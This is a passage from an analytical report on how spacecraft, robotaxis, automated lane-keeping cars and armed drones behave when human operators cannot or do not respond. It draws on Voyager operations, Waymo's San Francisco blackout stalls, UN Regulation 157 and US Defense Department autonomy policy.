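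Commands sent a week apart arrive about a week apart however far away the spacecraft is, so distance alone doesn't require a longer timer. Delay matters after the timer runs out, when the spacecraft changes something and the ground has to find out and reply. The Voyager team therefore also lengthened the intervals between the steps of the spacecraft's response.

*Voyager Approach to Maintaining Science Data Acquisition*, a 1997 plan from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), sets out those steps for the six-week timer:

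1. When the timer runs out, the software treats the silence as a fault in the spacecraft's own receiving equipment. It switches between combinations of redundant hardware. If a command gets through, the search ends, and the spacecraft keeps the combination that worked.
2. After two more weeks without a command, the first part of a stored plan called the Backup Mission Load takes effect. If the spacecraft is still running a temporary set of instructions from the ground, this part waits until a day after they finish.
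3. The software runs the search four times in all and then disables it permanently.
4. The second part of the stored plan takes effect 23 weeks and 4 days after the timer first ran out, which is almost seven months after the last command.

The silence could equally come from a broken antenna in Australia or a team too busy to send anything. But the spacecraft may be able to fix a faulty receiver, so it makes sense to try, even though the Voyager team had already learned that the attempt carries some risk.

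### The Backup Mission Load

In April 1978, less than eight months after Voyager 2's launch, controllers went a week without sending it a command. This let a timer run out, and the spacecraft switched to its other receiver, which could no longer track the frequency of incoming signals because a part had failed. The spacecraft then switched back, but the first receiver soon failed for good. Voyager 2 has depended on the damaged receiver ever since. It picks up only a very narrow band of frequencies, which shifts with temperature, so engineers have to keep estimating which frequency to transmit on.

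If that receiver had failed too, engineers could not have sent Voyager 2 any instructions for the planets ahead. They therefore stored a set of instructions on board, the first Backup Mission Load, which covered Jupiter and Saturn. After the Jupiter encounter in 1979, they replaced it with a version for Saturn and Uranus, which Voyager 2 would not reach until 1986. This version contained the minimum acceptable observations, including photographs. A spacecraft that only waited for new instructions would have flown past each planet without making these observations, and it could not have gone back.

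The load is a fallback goal. The spacecraft would give up the full mission and carry out a smaller one, which people on the ground had chosen years earlier in case they could no longer direct it.

Voyager 2 passed Neptune in 1989, and the next year both Voyagers began an extended mission to study the edge of the Sun's influence and the space beyond. By 1997 both carried the seventh version of the load. It was mainly meant to keep the spacecraft sending measurements of particles, magnetic fields and plasma waves for as long as they worked. It cancelled the rolls that calibrated the magnetometer and switched off the platform that held the cameras, but kept the calibrations that scientists would need to interpret the remaining data.

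The new mission made such a plan easier to write because its measurements repeat, while each observation of a planet happens once and needs its own instructions. The Voyagers had fewer than 1,700 words of memory for instructions and antenna pointing, but a repeating observation takes up almost the same space as a single one. Engineers could also store years of directions for keeping the antenna pointed at Earth. The directions originally ran to 2020 for Voyager 1 and 2017 for Voyager 2, and in 2009 the team extended both to 2030.

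A plan written this far ahead depends on predictions, and some were very inaccurate. In 1997 Voyager 2's memory held an instruction to stop using its gyroscopes in January 2004 to save power. The plan noted that it might be possible to postpone this until 2010. According to Matsumoto, the team used them in normal operations until March 2016. If the receiver had failed in 1998, the spacecraft would have stopped using them in 2004, 12 years earlier than it did.

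That instruction sat in a separate table of dated events, which run whether or not the spacecraft is in contact with Earth. The team can change a date while commands still get through, but if it does nothing, the shutdown goes ahead. In effect, the spacecraft proceeds by default and the team has several years to veto the shutdown, a far more usable window than the few seconds a drone pilot gets.

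By 2016 neither Voyager had ever activated its Backup Mission Load, so nobody knew from experience whether it would work in flight. The team also had few ways to check. Its hardware test bed did not survive a move to new offices in the early 1990s, and only one of the three types of onboard computer had a simulator. The staff had shrunk from about 50 people to the equivalent of 12, and many of the spacecraft's designers had died. The team still kept revising the load as the power supply fell and parts wore out, and in 2016 it was preparing to add a dated list of instruments to switch off.

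### An antenna two degrees off

On 21 July 2023, Voyager 2's operators sent it a series of planned commands that accidentally turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) reports that the spacecraft could then neither receive commands nor return data.

Voyager 2 resets its orientation several times a year, and the next reset was due on 15 October. Because the resets happen on scheduled dates, this one would correct an unforeseen pointing error even if no software had detected the loss of contact or identified its cause.

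The command-loss timer would have helped less. If it was still set to six weeks, it would have run out around 1 September, and the spacecraft would have started searching for a receiver fault that did not exist. The first part of the Backup Mission Load could have followed two weeks later, but neither step would have turned the antenna back.

The reset was 12 weeks away, which project manager Suzanne Dodd called "a long time to wait" (Michigan Public, 2023). The team first confirmed that the spacecraft was still operating by detecting its carrier signal, the faint radio wave onto which it normally encodes data. The Canberra station then sent a command at high power, in the hope that enough of it would reach the misaligned antenna. Data began to arrive 37 hours later, on 4 August. The mission did not depend on this attempt, because the team could still have waited for the scheduled reset in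 October if it failed.

### Setting a timer for planned silence

Operators sometimes know in advance that they will be unable to send commands. According to NASA, only one antenna, a 70-metre dish in Canberra, has enough power to send commands to the Voyagers. Upgrades took it out of service from 4 May 2025 to February 2026, except for brief periods in August and December. A six-week timer that last restarted on 4 May would have run out in mid-June.

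The same dish had been through an 11-month upgrade that began in March 2020. It sent Voyager 2 a test message at the end of October, almost eight months later. Arkansas Online reports that the message reset the command-loss timer and told the spacecraft to keep operating. A six-week timer would have run out in April. The timer's duration is programmable, and the team had probably lengthened it beforehand.

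A timer set to outlast the whole of a planned pause may be too long. Suppose a receiver had failed in May 2025 and the timer was set to run until March 2026. The spacecraft would have missed the commands sent in August and December. If the timer instead lasted slightly longer than the longest single gap between commands, it would run out soon after the missed commands in August, and the spacecraft could try its other hardware before December. A longer timer delays the repair of a dead receiver in normal operation, but that delay does little harm during a gap with no commands to receive.

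The Voyager team also has to consider what else might go wrong while nobody can intervene. Before the 2020 upgrade, the team put Voyager 2 into a quiet state that still let it return science data, and JPL said the onboard fault responses would have to handle any trouble. Before the 2025 upgrade, engineers revived a set of Voyager 1's thrusters unused since 2004, because deposits might clog the active set by the autumn.

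One of the spacecraft's automatic responses made this repair dangerous. If Voyager 1 drifted too far from its guide star, it would fire the old thrusters, which could cause a small explosion if their heaters were still cold. SpaceWar's *NASA's Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause* (2025) describes how the team first pointed the star tracker as precisely as possible. Signals from the spacecraft took more than 23 hours to arrive, so when the team saw the heaters warming up on 20 March, the risky part had ended almost a day earlier.

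STEREO's operators could not change the timer, which was built into the hardware. In 2015 each spacecraft was due to pass behind the Sun, where communication would be impossible for about three months. With its 72-hour limit, the timer would restart a healthy spacecraft about 30 times because of a silence that everybody expected. According to a NASA presentation (2015), the designers had not built STEREO for this.

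The operators decided to test the restart first by withholding commands. STEREO-A passed in July 2014. STEREO-B began its test on 27 September, and according to NASA's operations log, the timer ran out on 1 October and the spacecraft restarted as expected. Shortly afterwards, the operators lost contact with it. The restart was meant, according to SpaceRef, to clear faults that might be blocking commands, but STEREO-B had no such fault when the test began. NASA did not hear from it again until August 2016.

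The problem was more that the timer could not distinguish planned silence from a fault than that the number of hours was badly chosen. Operators can avoid this problem by telling the spacecraft about a coming gap, which the Voyager team can do with a single stored value.

### Stopping and waiting

Most spacecraft respond to a serious fault by entering safe mode. They stop normal work, put themselves in a stable state with enough power and heat, and wait for instructions. This resembles hold-by-default because the spacecraft stops, but the trigger is a fault rather than an unanswered request. In January 2020, for example, Voyager 2 switched off its science instruments after accidentally drawing too much power.

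Safe mode gives people time to diagnose a problem that software might make worse. On 18 and 19 October 2026, the ground could not detect a signal from Voyager 1. The signal came back on 20 October, before the team had sent any commands to fix the problem. JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) says that one group of thrusters had gone offline and their backups had turned on, a swap the software makes by itself, though engineers were still investigating why contact failed. A signal takes two days to travel to the spacecraft and back, so the engineers could hardly have made the swap sooner.

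Waiting works less well if the spacecraft shuts down too many of its activities. One of Voyager's fault responses originally halted everything the main computer was doing, including the updates that kept the antenna pointed at Earth. During a long enough wait, the spacecraft could have lost the link it needed to receive an answer. The Backup Mission Load had always needed an exception, because there would be nobody to wait for when it was running, so the software restarted the measurements and antenna pointing by itself.

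The team later extended this approach to normal operations. Matsumoto says that stopping and waiting was ideal during the planetary encounters but is no longer practical, because signals take longer to make the round trip and antenna time is scarce. In 2005 and 2006, the team activated software on both spacecraft, written in 1995, that restarts some critical functions after the fault. It first ran in 2014, when one of Voyager 1's processors halted, and restarted them successfully.

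NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) announced that on 14 November 2026 the team learned Voyager 1 had stopped sending science and engineering data, though it was still sending a strong carrier signal. No onboard response has fixed this latest fault. The command-loss timer doesn't cover a loss of data from the spacecraft to Earth. If commands still arrive, they keep resetting the timer, however little data comes back.

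In Foust's *Light-day journey* (2026), Dodd says that it takes two days to diagnose anything, so the team "can't do anything fast". A similar fault in November 2023 took until June 2024 to fix. The new fault was still unresolved on 27 November, according to Tangermann's *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (2026). The loss of data is serious, but it would be hard to argue that Voyager 1 should have more freedom to repair itself, because in 2023 engineers had to find the cause in an onboard computer from the 1970s, and nobody had written a response for that kind of problem.

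### Permission to choose

Safe mode and the Backup Mission Load both reduce what a spacecraft tries to do. Other missions have authorised spacecraft in advance to make their own choices during normal operation.

| System | What the spacecraft could choose | What stayed with the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent, 1999 | The order and timing of activities, and how to work around faults | The goals, and the power to end the experiment |
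| Autonomous Sciencecraft, from 2003 | Whether to add another observation of an event it had detected | The kinds of event, the follow-up observations and their priorities |
| AEGIS on Mars rovers, from 2010 | Which rock to photograph or measure | The type of rock, the instrument and when to use it |

Remote Agent was software that controlled Deep Space 1, a NASA test spacecraft, for parts of a week in May 1999. Controllers gave it goals such as photographing asteroids for navigation and running the ion engine. It planned how to meet them, carried out the plan and monitored the spacecraft for faults. When controllers simulated a camera that would not switch off, Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the fault.

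By this report's definition, this was not a goal change, since Remote Agent was finding another way to reach goals that people had set. It also did not have to ask before adopting each plan. In its most serious failure, a programming error left two parts of the software stuck waiting for each other, and the ion engine did not shut down when it should have. Ground controllers noticed and stepped in, and a shorter run a few days later completed the experiment's objectives. If signals had taken two days to reach the spacecraft and return, the engine would have kept running for much longer before anybody could help.

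The Autonomous Sciencecraft software did add goals. It ran on Earth Observing-1, a satellite that photographed the Earth's surface. Signal delay was negligible, but the satellite was in contact with the ground for only part of each day, and scientists normally took even longer to examine an image and request another. The software checked images on board for signs of volcanic heat, flooding or changes in ice. If it found any, it could schedule another image on a later pass, sometimes in place of a lower-priority observation. In 2004 it detected heat at Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, and scheduled another image without asking for approval.

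Scientists had already decided that an eruption was worth a second image and ranked it against other work, so the software decided only whether an eruption had occurred. This arrangement is much like the rule that sent the Navy's underwater vehicle away from sonar pings, except that a mistake here wasted only one photograph.

AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) chooses targets for Mars rovers. It first ran on Opportunity, where it pointed a camera. Curiosity has used it since 2016 to aim a laser that vaporises a tiny spot of rock so that an instrument can measure its composition. After a drive, the rover photographs its new surroundings. The software finds the outlines of rocks, discards those out of range or the wrong size, ranks the rest by properties scientists have chosen, such as brightness, and aims at the highest-ranked one. Perseverance has used a version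 with its own laser since 2022.

Without AEGIS, the rover would have to send its pictures to Earth and usually wait for a target in the next day's instructions. Most of that wait comes from the schedule of radio passes and the time people need to plan, and only a small part comes from the light delay of up to 44 minutes. Picking a rock doesn't really change the rover's goal, because the scientists asked it to measure a suitable rock and left open which one.

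A later system on Perseverance makes a narrower choice, which is where on a single rock to measure for longer. PIXL, an X-ray instrument on the rover's arm, scans the rock point by point, and its software can stop at a point when it detects a mineral that scientists have listed. If it waited for people on Earth to see the first scan, the rover might already have moved its arm or driven on.

The length of the delay does not explain how much freedom these systems had. Earth Observing-1 could add observations on its own even though its communication delay was almost zero, while Voyager 1, which has to wait two days for an answer, follows a fixed plan. One reason is Voyager's small memory. Another is that a mistake could be permanent. If Voyager 1 turned its antenna the wrong way in pursuit of a new goal, its operators might never be able to correct it, whereas a rover that measures a dull rock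 loses a few minutes and can measure a better one tomorrow.

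## Automated cars that ask a human and wait

Unlike a Mars rover, a driverless car that stops to wait for an answer may block a junction. Robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, sometimes ask remote staff to confirm a manoeuvre, such as crossing a junction where the traffic lights have failed. These are not requests to change a goal, because the car is still trying to take its passenger to the same address, but they provide an unusually well-recorded example of how waiting by default can fail. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco led to more requests than the staff could handle, and both Waymo and the city later published figures on what followed.

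### Who answers the cars

The operator here is Waymo's Remote Assistance team. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its members do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. A car sends a specific question, a person answers it, and the driving software can use or reject the answer. In February 2026, about 70 members were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and staff in the United States, and 250 milliseconds between a car and staff abroad. If the link is working, a delay of several minutes is therefore almost entirely time spent waiting for a person.

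Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that its cars treat dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes, though, a car sends staff a request to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go, and waits until they deal with it. Waymo calls the staff's answers advice, and the software may reject a yes. But because the car did not set off without an answer, the arrangement worked much like an approval requirement.

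By default, the cars stopped and waited for an answer, with no timeout. The office agent Friday started with the same policy. Waymo writes in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

### The blackout

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The main events below are taken from Waymo's filing and the city's records.

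| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble crossing |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed their usual volume |
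| 5:28 pm | City staff first phone Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city's reports of trouble with driverless cars peak |

Videos showed cars stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo resumed service the next day except where the power was still off.

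Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 such retrievals. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops rather than cars, which averaged almost two long stops each.

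Waymo cautions that not all of these stops came from requests about dark junctions. Some cars were stuck in congestion, held up by other drivers' erratic behaviour, or yielding to another stationary vehicle. The company adds that an expert would have to review each stop to be certain that the car needed the help it received. This is a reasonable caveat, but Waymo has records that could resolve it. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that the company declined to give the number of stalled cars at a conference with the regulator in early January, citing trade secrets. It disclosed the total three weeks later, but at a city hearing in March it still would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The published total therefore does not distinguish short stops from long ones.

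The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than four crossings for each long stop. So at most dark signals, the cars either did not ask or got an answer fairly quickly.

### What the city recorded

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) combines records from the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments. The agency found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 reports described Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one bus or tram was 41 minutes late.

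Three incidents affected the fire department. At 5:14 pm an ambulance set out for an address near 7th Street, and a stationary Waymo car blocked its way. Staff phoned Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At about the same time, another Waymo car was blocking Grant Avenue and kept a fire crew from reaching a burning building. The city had already sent driverless-car companies two messages telling them to keep out of the area. A dispatcher phoned Waymo about the Grant Avenue car at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

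The backlog is a less likely explanation for the third incident, the car near the substation at 2:20 pm, because Waymo says requests did not surge until more than two and a half hours later. The city's records show that stationary cars got in the way of emergency crews, but they do not give the reason for any of the three stops, so an unanswered request may not have been the cause each time.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At the March hearing, Waymo attributed the slow hotline answers to the same surge in requests that had delayed its replies to the cars. People beside a car who could see what was wrong therefore had to wait for Waymo, as the cars did. The hotline had also failed during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting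 an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

These figures probably understate the disruption. 911 calls were about 40% above average, and city staff were too busy with the emergency to make recording trouble with robotaxis a priority. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. SFMTA also concedes that the effects of the stranded cars are difficult to separate from those of the power cut.

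The reports peaked after Waymo suspended its service. The suspension turned away new passengers, but cars already waiting for an answer still needed one, and cars on their way to a depot may have had more dark junctions to cross. Some people may also have reported a blocked street only after being stuck in it for a while.

### How a backlog forms

A queue grows whenever requests arrive faster than people can answer them, even if the difference is small. Suppose that 70 people are on duty and each takes 30 seconds to deal with a request. Together they can clear 140 requests a minute. If 160 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour 600 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point waits more than four minutes (600/140).

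The 30 seconds and the 160 requests are invented. The 70 is Waymo's worldwide staffing for February 2026, and the company has not published how many staff were on duty during the blackout.

In this example, the staff could keep up with 130 requests a minute indefinitely. At 160 a minute, waits would pass the regulator's two-minute threshold for a stoppage after 14 minutes. If requests fell to 120 a minute after half an hour at that rate, the staff would need another half an hour to clear the 600 that had built up.

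The real queue was probably shorter, because 600 cars would be nearly three-quarters of all the cars that drove in the area at any point. A car waiting at one junction also doesn't reach another and ask about that one, so the queue grows more slowly as it gets longer, but only because so many cars have stopped.

Staffing for an ordinary day isn't enough for a blackout. Cars usually become uncertain for mostly unrelated reasons, so their requests are spread out, but a blackout makes hundreds of them uncertain about the same thing within a few minutes. Any group of agents that share an operator can overload that person in this way, including software agents waiting at approval prompts.

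The order of the answers matters too. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, noticed in images from the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer the third car in a line first, it still can't move until the car at the front gets an answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause "spiraling delays" worse than the staff shortage alone would. He was speculating, and he also raised the possibilities that the outage had cut the cars' wireless links or that the cars had rejected every suggestion the staff made. Waymo's later account supports the idea of a backlog but doesn't show how well the company managed the queue.

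### Why the cars did not pull over

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes seven companies' answers to questions about their remote staff. Several companies said that a car that cannot communicate with those staff in time is often designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling off to the side of the road. The report cites a letter from Waymo for this.

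Yet Waymo told its regulator that cars at dark junctions wait until they get an answer. Both statements could be true if a poor connection triggers the fallback but a slow operator doesn't. The senator's report gives a network interruption and high communication delay as the reasons a car might pull over. During the blackout, a car with a good connection would have had neither reason, even if nobody had looked at its question for ten minutes. Waymo hasn't confirmed this explanation, but it fits what happened. If it is right, the cars had a procedure for a lost link, as drones do, and none for an operator who was connected but busy.

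A wrong answer can also do harm. The same report describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The car could have rejected the advice but did not. Changing what the car does when no one answers would not have helped, just as it would not have helped with the airline pilots who approved instructions they had misunderstood.

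### What Waymo changed

A proceed-by-default rule would have cleared the junctions faster. For example, after a minute without an answer, a car could have treated the junction as a four-way stop and crossed in turn. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the software could usually manage this, but many of them were easy enough that the cars didn't request confirmation. Judging the rule would require knowing how often staff told a waiting car not to go. If they almost never did, the confirmations added little safety. Waymo has not published this figure, and all seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their cars request help.

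Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which signals to cars there that traffic lights are likely to be dark. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the March hearing that in a region-wide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

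This amounts to advance authorisation, with one decision about a region replacing hundreds about junctions. The change is sensible because staff were repeatedly answering nearly the same question. In the invented example, ten more staff would stop the queue from growing but would never clear it. Halving the requests to 80 a minute would clear all 600 waiting requests in ten minutes.

Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. On 20 December, 55 minutes passed between the surge and the decision to suspend rides. In the example, someone who acted on an alert after five minutes would face a queue of 100 and a wait of 43 seconds. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a system for prioritizing problems and had trained hotline staff further. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes another manager, Sam Cooper,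 as saying that a line of communication would now always be open for large-scale events. But Waymo would not tell the city's supervisors how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would have more capacity to respond.

SFMTA, the city's transportation agency, asked the state to go further and require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about the plans and test them in exercises. A fix for dark traffic lights will not necessarily help after an earthquake, when the cars may need human help with different problems.

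### Later incidents

Waymo's cars have obstructed traffic since then, though not always because they were unsure what to do. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday. They would have stopped whether or not they were designed to ask a human and wait. KTVU reported that a video showed a Waymo car in Austin blocking a street that emergency crews needed to reach a mass shooting. In November, floods in San Francisco stalled several more cars (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026).

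The most serious regulatory action of the year came after cars made the opposite error and kept going when they should have stopped. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the state had barred Waymo's cars from its freeways starting 11 November. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

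Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that on 20 November Waymo issued a recall, in the form of a software update, over how its cars handled closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions. Manual control matters for the blackout remedy because police had to direct traffic at some of San Francisco's dark junctions. A car with permission to treat every dark junction in a region as a four-way stop still has to notice an officer directing traffic at one. There is no evidence that the blackout setting caused the problems behind the recall, but those problems show a situation where a general permission could be wrong and asking a human might help.

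### Ten seconds to take the wheel

In some automated cars, the operator is a driver inside, and an international rule limits how long the car may wait for that person. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed on roads that have a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the current one allows up to 130 km/h.

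When the system reaches something it can't handle, such as roadworks or bad weather, it asks the driver to take over. This is not a request to change a goal, and it isn't quite a request for permission either, since the car wants the driver to do the driving. The sequence is:

1. The car shows a visual warning along with a sound or vibration. It keeps driving and may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it.
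2. Within four seconds, it must make the warning stronger, and while it is moving this must include a vibration or something else the driver can feel.
3. If the driver has not responded, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to bring itself to a standstill. It may not begin this until at least ten seconds after it first asked, except after a severe failure.
4. During the manoeuvre the car switches on its hazard lights and normally aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

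At 130 km/h a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at the normal limit takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. A car that kept its speed during the warning would stop more than half a kilometre from where it first asked the driver to take over.

The stop is a fallback goal, which replaces completing the journey with reaching a standstill safely. The regulation also allows for a late answer, so a driver who wakes up halfway through the manoeuvre can still take control. Once the car has stopped, it must not move off without manual input, and the driver cannot switch the system back on until the engine is restarted.

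Two other provisions deal with problems that the San Francisco cars had. If the car knows in advance that it will have to hand over control, for example at a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before that point if nobody answers. The car also monitors whether the driver is available, using signs such as eye blinks and head movements. If it can't confirm that the driver is available, it gives a warning and, at most 15 seconds later, asks the driver to take over. The car can therefore detect that the driver is asleep before it urgently needs an answer. Waymo's cars had no equivalent way to detect that the remote staff were overloaded, or at least did not act on that information.

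These timings seem current. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks changes to the rule, lists four later supplements, and none of its summaries mentions a change to the ten seconds. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a fifth, which would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under a newer regulation for fully automated driving.

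A ten-second timeout would not have been enough in San Francisco, because where the car stops also matters. Regulation 157 allows a car to stop in its own lane. The robotaxis had already stopped in their lanes, so a timeout that ended in a stop there would not have moved them.

### Whether a live lane is a safe place to stop

Smith has argued for years that stopping in a live traffic lane should not normally count as a safe fallback. He is criticizing J3016, in which the engineering body SAE International defines the levels of driving automation. At level 3 the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over. At level 4 the system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Under J3016, that condition can vary with the circumstances, including failures of the driving system.

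In an essay published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022), Smith splits the idea into an attainable condition and an expected condition. The attainable condition is the best that a particular car can achieve given its faults. The expected condition is what a working driving system should achieve in the same vehicle on the same road. He proposes that the expected condition should at minimum be a stop outside any active travel lane, unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it.

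If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driving system could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the attainable condition and the expected one. The same is true if a blizzard suddenly blocks a narrow road. But a car that hits a deer might lose the sensors it needs to check whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best it can do, even though the wheels, brakes and road would have allowed something better. Smith counts this as a failure of the driving system, even if a forgivable one.

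His main argument is that the definition of level 4 becomes circular without such a minimum. If the minimal risk condition is whatever the system can achieve, every system achieves it. A car that can only stop in its lane when the human doesn't respond would then qualify as level 4, although such a car is the standard example of level 3.

Smith admits that it can be hard to say where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins; a brake actuator, for example, might belong to either. This matters because a breakdown would excuse a stop in the lane if it counted as a vehicle fault but not if it counted as a driving system fault. The difficulty seems manageable, since J3016 already relies on a similar distinction elsewhere.

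Before the blackout, Smith had written that he did not know what Waymo's cars did while they waited for remote help. He thought level 3 was arguably the better label if they simply paused in a live lane where a human driver would not. Waymo has since confirmed in a filing that some cars waited at junctions. When a car was at the front of the line with a clear road ahead, only the confirmation rule kept it from moving, so by Smith's test the driving system had failed.

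Smith's test works less well for the car behind. If that car is blocked by another Waymo waiting for an answer, the test would still excuse it, because its surroundings prevented it from moving. In principle, a company's stationary cars could fill a street and only the first would count as having failed. Smith's complaint that companies treat each car as independent suggests judging the fleet as a whole.

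Regulators have moved only partway towards his position. Regulation 157 requires a car to stop where the reduction of risk is the greatest "achievable under the given circumstances". Those circumstances include system failures, so this requirement resembles his attainable condition. However, a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, which gives faster cars a way to reach the shoulder. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's new mandatory standard goes further by requiring every level 3 system to be able to change lanes when the human fails to take over, and it applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027.

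The newer UN regulation covers cars that need no driver. A UN forum approved it in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), and it will take effect only in member countries that do not object or opt out. It uses the term "mitigated risk condition", and the proposed guidance lists the possible results as stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). In April 2026, SAE pointed out that the regulation did not define an unsafe place to stop or require companies to report a stop in one (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A company could therefore record that a car reached its mitigated risk condition even if the car blocked an ambulance.

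Smith's minimum is a good rule for motorways but harder to follow at a city junction, where there may be no shoulder, parked cars may line the kerb, and the nearest free space may be across the junction. The car would have to ask while it still had somewhere to pull in, as a car under Regulation 157 must before a motorway exit. Dark traffic lights are often visible from some way off, so a robotaxi could send its question as it approached and turn into a side street or loading bay if no answer came.

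## Weapons that lose contact with their operator

An armed drone may lose contact with its operator while on its way to a target. The main US policy on how much such a weapon may then decide for itself is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. The original version had a rule about lost communications, which the department left out when it reissued the directive in January 2023.

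### The 2012 clause

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further input.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon with "degraded or lost communications" would not select and attack a target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The requirement applied to weapons on unmanned platforms, such as a missile on a drone.

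The operator has approved one goal, destroying a particular target, and that approval still holds if the link is lost. Attacking something else would be a goal change. The weapon sends no request for one, and nobody can approve it while the link is down. The clause was therefore a form of hold-by-default. It didn't settle whether the weapon should keep its present goal or stop, so a drone could finish its approved attack, circle or fly home.

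How much the clause allowed depended on what counted as a selected target. The 2012 text did not define "specific target group", and the term caused considerable confusion, according to Scharre (2023) in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, who led the working group that drafted the original directive. The 2023 version defines the term as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and excludes a general type, such as one model of tank. If an operator selects a column of six tanks and the link then fails, the weapon may attack any of the six, but attacking a seventh tank of the same model ten kilometres away would be a goal change.

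The clause didn't apply to weapons on crewed vehicles, to supervised air defences, or to autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The whole directive excludes mines, cyber operations, unarmed drones, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand, and it binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the CIA, which has used armed drones, is not covered.

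The clause allowed exceptions. Three senior officials could approve a weapon that fell outside it, once before development and again before fielding, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive this review if the military need was urgent.

### What the 2023 version changed

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has no equivalent clause. Neither Scharre's annotated comparison nor Human Rights Watch's critical review mentions the omission.

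Much of the protection remains in another form. A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from the senior review only if its designers don't intend it to work autonomously in any mode. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode, so it would normally need senior approval.

| What the weapon does after losing its link | Goal change? | 2012 version | 2023 version |
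|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the target its operator selected | No | Allowed | Allowed, within limits of time and area |
| Attacks another member of a group its operator selected | No | Allowed | Allowed, within limits of time and area |
| Selects and attacks a new target | Yes | Barred on unmanned platforms without senior approval | Counts as autonomous and normally needs senior approval |
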